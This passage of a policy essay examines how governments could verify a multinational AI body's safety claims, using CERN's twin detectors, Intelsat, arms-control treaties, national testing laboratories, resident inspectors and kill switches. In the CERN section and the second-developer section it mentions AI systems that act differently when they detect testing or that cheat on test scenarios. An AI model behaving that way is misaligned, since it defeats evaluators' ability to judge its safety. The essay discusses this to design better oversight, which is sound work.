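Johnson proposed that judges ask questions a layperson could answer, such as whether the theory behind the safety case had recently changed, whether the people who made the case had been wrong before, whether they had a motive to believe its conclusion, and what pressure they were under. The AEC of 1965 would have done badly on these tests, and a judge could have seen that without understanding reactors. CERN is a harder case. An earlier CERN review had relied more heavily on the theory that small black holes evaporate,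 which nobody has observed. Relying less on that theory later could look suspicious, but it also made the argument stronger, because the evidence from white dwarfs would settle the matter even if the theory were wrong.

A government without AI specialists could apply the same tests to the AI body if it could see the drafts, the objections and the internal correspondence. The tests would help it decide when to distrust a report, but they could not show that a system was safe, since careful and honest people can still be wrong.

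### Two detectors on one machine

Physicists had no second LHC to confirm what the first one found, so CERN built two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on the same ring. About 3,000 scientists worked on each. The two teams measured particles with different magnets and materials, wrote separate analyses, and competed to be first.

In July 2012 the ATLAS and CMS teams both announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. The particle decays too quickly to see directly, so the teams looked for an excess of the particles it decays into, such as pairs of photons with the same combined energy. Each team's result met the field's standard for a discovery, meaning that random background would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. In papers published that summer, ATLAS put the particle's mass at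 126.0 GeV and CMS at 125.3, each with an error of about 0.6. The expected error on the difference is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, so the gap of 0.7 was well within chance. Instrument faults would have been very unlikely to produce an excess at nearly the same mass in both detectors.

A second team can also catch a mistake. In 2011 the OPERA team timed particles called neutrinos that CERN had sent through the ground to a laboratory in Italy, and they seemed to travel faster than light. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same source and found nothing unusual. OPERA traced its result mainly to a loose fibre-optic cable.

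Having two teams does not protect against every error. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported an excess of photon pairs at about 750 GeV, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it before it disappeared as more data came in. Both teams also rely on the same beams and much of the same theory and simulation software, so their errors are not fully independent. Physicists did have some evidence from a different machine in 2012, when teams at Fermilab, near Chicago, found weaker signs of the new particle in data from a collider that had closed the year before.

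The AI body could copy the two teams by having separate groups test each system with their own methods, but it would be harder to make those groups as independent. Most ATLAS and CMS scientists work for universities and national laboratories in dozens of countries, so CERN does not pay their salaries or decide their promotions. They can also publish their results, which physicists elsewhere can test against theory. Two departments of a secretariat under the same director would have less reason to contradict each other. They would also be studying a system that might behave differently when it could tell it was being tested, a problem physicists do not face with the Higgs boson.

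## What a treaty could require so that members can check the AI body

A government would have the most influence over the AI body's treaty before signing it, while the project still needed its engineers, chip factories or AI companies. Intelsat's members could wait for better terms. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments accepted interim terms in 1964 that gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, because everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

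The draft treaty in MacAskill's note for Forethought is also interim. Members would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. By then members' expertise would probably be out of date and their bargaining position weaker, so any right to check the body's reports should be in the first treaty.

### A second developer

Members would learn most about the AI body from another developer that it did not control. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) proposed a partnership that would pool the money, chips and researchers of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. Its purpose was to free these countries from dependence on American and Chinese systems, but because it would train its own models, it might also be able to evaluate the AI body's.

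A joint AI project would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading computing cluster would rise from about $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, or about $2 billion each for ten countries sharing one. The researchers also expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion over the same period, but warned readers to treat such figures with caution. The partners would also start far behind the United States. In October 2025 the other G7 countries had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The partners' main strength is people, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

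A second developer would keep engineers in practice and give members something to compare. If testers tested both developers' systems on the same 25 scenarios, they would have 50 results for 27 unknowns and could tell which system cheated more. They could not tell whether both were honest or the scenarios were too easy, but the second developer's engineers could help design harder ones.

The main objection to a second developer is that it would bring back the race the monopoly was meant to end and give thieves a second target. A treaty could reduce the first danger by limiting the second developer to training systems no larger than those the AI body had already finished and tested. MacAskill's draft leaves some room for this, because members could train large systems with the project's approval. But the AI body would then decide how capable its own checker could become, so the treaty itself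 would have to set the limit.

A second developer would probably fail slowly, as its systems scored further below the AI body's each year, its best researchers left, and it started asking the body for help. Abecassis and colleagues argue that investing in one would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would produce trained engineers, good datasets and governments better able to use AI. The engineers would be the most valuable of these to a member that wants to check the AI body.

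### Two teams inside the body

If members refused to allow a second developer, they could ask for competing teams inside the AI body. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a project run by the US government have a separate team for each approach to safety, because nobody yet knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one approach looked promising. Meeting and merging make sense for research, but teams meant to check each other should stay apart, as the groups behind CERN's two detectors did.

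Two teams that each built systems would have to split the budget. If the cost of the largest training run grows 2.4 times a year, as Abecassis and colleagues assume, a team with half the money is nine or ten months behind where a single team would be. Having two teams test the same system would cost far less, and members could use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many faults both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 faults are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If its 20 faults are also 40 per cent of all faults, there are 50 altogether, of which the teams have found 38 and missed about 12.

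This calculation underestimates the number of missed faults if both teams tend to miss the same ones, because their findings then overlap too much. Teams that share a director, training and tools could easily have this problem, and to outsiders their agreement would look like evidence that few faults remain. Members could check by having someone hide faults in a test system and seeing whether the two teams miss the same ones.

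### National testing laboratories

Governments could also insist on testing the body's systems themselves. The terms outside evaluators work under today would be a poor model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes inconsistent access to models, information that evaluators often cannot verify, and testing periods of days rather than weeks. It treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate questions, so a treaty that guaranteed only access could leave a government's laboratory with too little information or time to test properly.

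The treaty could also require the body to give members computing power for tests, because a search for a dangerous ability is more likely to miss it when less effort goes into the search. One per cent of the computing used in a training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 7,000 H100 chips for 40 days. If ten national laboratories each had that much for every new system, the body would use a tenth as much computing for testing as for training. Smaller members would probably have to share a laboratory.

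By the formula, the AI body's report (b = 20) has an information advantage of 20/21, or 95 per cent, for a member with no other source of evidence. If that member had a laboratory half as precise as the report, with independent errors (s = 10), the advantage would fall to 20/(1 + 10 + 20), or 65 per cent.

The laboratory would achieve much less if it reused the AI body's tests. Suppose the tests themselves cause four fifths of the variance in the report's error, perhaps because the scenarios gave the system little reason to cheat. The laboratory's results would share that part of the error, so they would add only about 0.6 to the precision of the report, instead of 10.

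| Member's laboratory | Variance with the report | Information advantage | Smallest misreported result that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 95% | 2.0 |
| Designs its own tests | 0.032 | 65% | 0.75 |
| Reuses the body's tests | 0.046 | 93% | 0.5 |

The last column, in the same units as before, shows one advantage of reusing the tests. When two laboratories run the same test, its flaws affect both sets of results, so the results should agree closely, which makes a false figure easier to spot. Repeating the body's tests is therefore a good way to catch staff who misreport results, but it is a bad way to find out whether the system is safe. A national laboratory should spend a little of its time on repeats and most of it on tests that the staff have never seen.

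Better technology could let laboratories examine more of a system without being able to copy it. One option is secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer whose contents even its owner cannot read. Another is zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing anything else about the model. Like repeating a test, such a proof could confirm the score but not the quality of the test.

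Members would notice that the laboratory was failing if its results regularly arrived after the vote or the body kept turning down its requests. The guarantee of access would then be of little use. The treaty could require the body to publish how long each request had waited.

### Members' staff inside the body

An official who works in the AI body's building could see experiments that the staff dropped, as well as the finished systems available to a laboratory. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

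*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. This draft treaty, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it started. They could not take storage devices or data away. The two countries could also place auditors in organisations that might be hiding banned research.

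The AI body's members could adopt the same rules for its training runs. Unlike evaluators at today's companies, treaty inspectors would not depend on the developer's goodwill. They would work for their own governments, not for the secretariat, so the treaty would have to exempt them from the usual ban on taking outside instructions. If inspectors from rival countries worked in pairs and reported separately, it would be harder for one government to slant the findings.

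Any inspector could be a spy, and a body that worried about this would keep inspectors away from its most sensitive work. They might then see only the summaries that everyone else reads. Long postings could have a similar effect if inspectors came to depend on the staff for company and information. In either case, their reports would stop containing anything the body had not already announced. Governments could check for this by comparing the reports with the body's announcements.

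### Reports that fall due automatically

In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission kept its accident figures from the public partly by never finishing the study. A treaty could prevent this by fixing in advance when the staff must report. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends three triggers: a date, such as the end of each quarter; a set increase in computing power; and the discovery of any ability on an agreed list.

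The number of reports depends heavily on how large an increase triggers one. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever a model's effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's when it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's when it rose sixfold. Applied to reports, those rules would trigger nine, four and three respectively between MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ operations and the 10²⁷ in MacAskill's draft.

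Effective computing power also includes gains from better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a doubling rule would trigger a report about every seven and a half months even if the body never bought another chip. But members would have to take the staff's word for the improvement. The staff would also decide whether a test had found a listed ability, and could delay the test. A date is the hardest trigger to avoid, because everyone can see when a report is late.

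Hastings-Woodhouse would set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for halting work, to give leaders time to think. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, the American system for alerting the President and other senior officials to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

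In that plan, the reports would go to the project's board, senior US officials and internal reviewers. For the AI body, the treaty would have to add every member government to the recipients and require that each warning reach all of them at the same moment, so that the host country did not hear first. This would cost little, but the body would still be writing the reports itself. In the formula, the reports raise b rather than s, so members would know more but also depend more on the secretariat.

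### Split weights and shared kill switches

The split model weights and shared kill switches that MacAskill proposes would give members power over the systems but no information about them. Without that information, a prime minister would have to guess when to use a kill switch and might shut down a system that hospitals relied on.

The split weights could still help members get information, because any four of the nine founders could refuse to unlock a new system until they had seen its test results. This would work only before the first use, because somebody might keep a copy once the body had decrypted the weights to run the system, and a later refusal would then achieve nothing.

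Members could hold drills to test whether the switches worked, but they might not find out about a secret copy until someone used it.

### An evaluation office and a way to dissent

The IMF's evaluators were able to survey its staff, which let them show that staff rated countries' data more kindly in published reports than in private. An office with similar access to the AI body's staff and files could tell members how often past safety findings had turned out wrong. The office would cost little, but it would work too slowly to affect most votes.

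Hastings-Woodhouse recommends two separate offices for an American project. An audit team would look for weaknesses in the safety work and might have its own inspector general, an official who in the US government can demand records and investigate complaints. A risk-monitoring team, with no part in deciding what to build, would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of a system's development and forecast the risk several stages ahead. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council did not recommend separating the people who assess risks from those who manage them, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify the separation here.

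Written forecasts would give members a record to check. If the monitoring team forecast that the next system would be unable to do certain things, and the system could do half of them, members would know to give the team's other forecasts less weight. Nobody could score its estimates of catastrophe this way, and members might wrongly trust them because its other forecasts had been good. An office that evaluates the body fails when its staff expect to return to jobs there, so the treaty should fund the office separately and bar its senior staff from working for the body for some years. Members should be suspicious if the body readily accepted all of the office's recommendations.

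Staff who see a problem also need somewhere to report it. Some American agencies have dissent channels that only make sure leaders hear a complaint, while others have channels that try to resolve it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the technical argument. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the second kind and suggests that a representative speak for the employee, who could then stay anonymous. Employees sometimes face retaliation even where agencies forbid it. The whistleblower law for government contractors protects those who report a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove for an AI risk that experts dispute. One alternative is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

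These channels would lead only to the body's own leaders. Scher and colleagues would also let people report to any member government, cancel contract terms that prevent this, and offer asylum to those who report and their families. This conflicts with the MAGIC proposal, under which scientists could go to prison for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. A compromise would be to let staff speak freely to a few officials with security clearance in each member government, but not to the press. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and a spy could use the channel.

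If staff never used the channel, they might have no concerns or they might be afraid to report them. Anonymous staff surveys by the evaluation office would help to tell which. National testing laboratories would also make it easier for staff to speak out, because they could employ people who had left the body and had no other developer to work for.

### Who gathers the evidence

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, no country or international body would build frontier systems. A technical body would track chips, monitor data centres and review permitted training runs. It would not have an intelligence service, because Scher and colleagues think building a good enough one would be unprecedented, and unnecessary when governments already have their own. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or other remote monitoring.

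This preserves independent sources of information, but not equally for all members. The United States and China would each run a full verification effort and receive everything the technical body collected, unfiltered. Other members would receive less. When the technical body tested a model, its own officials would run the tests, and governments that had not trained the model might receive only a summary. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the United States and China would both have to agree to it. The country concerned would then have to allow the inspection within 24 hours. Washington could therefore block a Brazilian request to inspect an American data centre.

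MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would each put the systems and most of the evidence about them in one organisation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody would have a new frontier system to judge, so there would be much less to know, but members would give up any medicines and other benefits such systems might have produced. A government that wanted those benefits could still borrow from the draft by asking for unfiltered data for every member and a promise that the AI body would not conceal its power use or hide its buildings from satellites.

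### Who may inspect and who may object

Past treaties give some idea of what negotiators usually obtain. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 ways of verifying compliance in 31 arms-control agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among more than two countries, they did so in 53 per cent of cases, and a treaty organisation or an existing outside body carried out the rest.

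Organisations carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, where one party suspected another of cheating, though they handled only about a fifth of the cases overall. Thirteen is a small number, but the pattern makes sense, since an accused government would rather admit officials from an organisation than from its accuser. The AI body itself might be the suspect, however, so members would need the right to inspect it.

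Another team, at a 2026 AI safety hackathon, studied 128 arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database and coded each for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two countries had stronger inspections and heavier duties than those among many countries, which offered more consultation.

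The team acknowledged that its coding shows whether an agreement contains a procedure but not whom the procedure affects. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild on paper, yet most of its inspections fall on countries without nuclear weapons. The coding also left out whether countries had freely consented and whether they could leave without serious consequences. A count of clauses doesn't show that treaties with more recourse worked better. The agreements were also mainly about monitoring governments, not an international organisation.

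The finding is still a useful warning to negotiators, because rights to object seem to be the ones treaties tend to neglect. If a national laboratory found a system dangerous and the secretariat disagreed, the laboratory could only complain unless the treaty set out a procedure for objections. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that received a formal concern would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Members of the AI body could ask for similar deadlines. They could also ask that the laboratory's objection go to every member in its own words, and that the next training run not start until the objection has been answered in writing.

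Governments might abuse this right to delay a project for other reasons. A yearly limit on objections would help. Scher and colleagues set a similar limit of 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. Members would know that the right had failed if the secretariat answered most objections by saying that the reasons were secret.

### Wide access against protection from theft

Nearly all these remedies give more people access to the AI body's systems, and there is a strong case for keeping people out because nobody could recall a stolen copy of the model weights. Suppose each site holding the weights has a 2 per cent chance of theft each year. Over five years, a single site would have about a 10 per cent chance of theft. If ten national laboratories also held copies, the chance of at least one theft would be about 67 per cent. The 2 per cent is a guess, but the chance rises steeply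 with the number of sites at any plausible figure.

MacAskill's note lists weaker security as one drawback of including more countries in a project. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this might be reason enough not to build one.

Intelsat faced this choice in a different form. Its members had free access to all its inventions, technical data and information, and a country that knew how a satellite worked still needed rockets to launch one. But American export controls kept technical information from Intelsat where satellite technology had military uses, and most of the AI body's work might have military uses.

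The case for wide access is that secrecy hides errors as well as protecting weapons, as the dispute over emergency cooling in American reactors showed. Secrecy also does not reliably stop spies, who got inside the Manhattan Project. Members who cannot check a project that could affect their survival have a reason to leave it or to build their own in secret, which would be worse for security than admitting inspectors. Abecassis and colleagues add that countries with different interests find it harder to agree to withhold a technology from everyone else.

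Governments can check much of the body's work while keeping its technology secure, because most checks do not require the weights to leave the building. A national laboratory could send in its tests and get the results back. Laboratory staff could also travel to the body to retrain a system and see what it would do without safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes two precautions for such work: "clean rooms", which are isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in competitive decisions. A treaty could bar laboratory staff who had seen the body's algorithms from working on their own country's AI for several years.

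The harder conflict is over what the visitors may tell their governments. A laboratory that found the system could help someone make a virus would have to explain how it knew, and the explanation might itself be dangerous. Forethought's report suggests giving a few founding members full technical access and later members less. This would limit how many people know the secrets, but most governments would have to decide whether to believe the founders as well as the secretariat.

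A fairer arrangement would let every member nominate specialists to a shared laboratory, where they could see everything but report home only their conclusion and how confident they were in it. A member such as Bolivia would then have a judgment from someone it had chosen, but not the evidence behind it. The secretariat might keep widening the definition of dangerous information until the specialists could see very little. To help expose this, the treaty could require the secretariat to log every refusal of access with a reason, and let the evaluation office examine a random sample of the refusals each year.
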